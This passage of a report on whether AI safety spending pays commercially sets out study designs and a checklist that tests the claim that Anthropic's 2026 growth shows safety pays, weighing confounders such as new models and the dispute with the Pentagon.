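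| Legal thresholds | Effect of required safety measures on developers near the limit | The largest developers; the payoff of acting alone | State regulators for safety reports; developers for revenue |
| Before and after a law | Effect of a rule that binds all large rivals | Other changes at the same time; the payoff of acting alone | Regulators, developers and their customers |

Developers hold the most useful data but have reasons to publish results selectively. A company might not want investors to learn that its safeguards drove customers away, or rivals to copy safeguards that attracted customers. An outside group could reduce this bias by agreeing on the study design in advance and securing the right to publish whatever it finds.

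### A checklist for one claim

These tests can be applied by anyone who hears that "Anthropic's growth shows that safety pays".

| Question | Answer for this claim |
| --- | --- |
| What counts as the payoff? | Growth, but the claim doesn't say whether in revenue, profit, market share or valuation, or over what period. |
| Which safety investment produced it? | The claim names none. Anthropic's tests, safeguards, contract terms and policies could have different effects. |
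| What was the alternative? | The same money spent on capability. Nobody has shown what that would have earned. |
| What else changed? | New models, popular coding tools, and publicity from the dispute with the Pentagon. |
| Could growth have caused the safety spending? | Yes. A richer company can afford more of it. |
| How many cases are there? | One, which people picked because it grew. |
| Is this a fact or a belief? | The growth is a fact. Its cause is a belief, and Anthropic benefits when buyers and investors share it. |
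| What would count against the claim? | Slower growth after a safety improvement, or faster growth after a cut, with other causes ruled out. |

Anthropic's record in 2026 doesn't fit the claim neatly. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, just after it had removed its pause commitment. Someone could use the same reasoning, with equally poor evidence, to argue that weakening a safety policy pays. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that the market rewarded the visible refusal of the Pentagon's terms and ignored the quieter policy change. That is plausible, but new models came out in the same months and could also explain the rise.

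Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter doesn't support the claim either. Mowshowitz attributes it to Fable 5's data retention rules and to models that compared less well with OpenAI's. If he is right, customers responded strongly to model quality.

Anthropic's growth does support the more modest claim that a developer can spend visibly on safety, refuse a powerful customer's terms and still become one of the fastest-growing companies in its industry. This growth is evidence against the view that such a company is bound to fail commercially. It remains unknown whether Anthropic would have grown faster or slower with less safety work.
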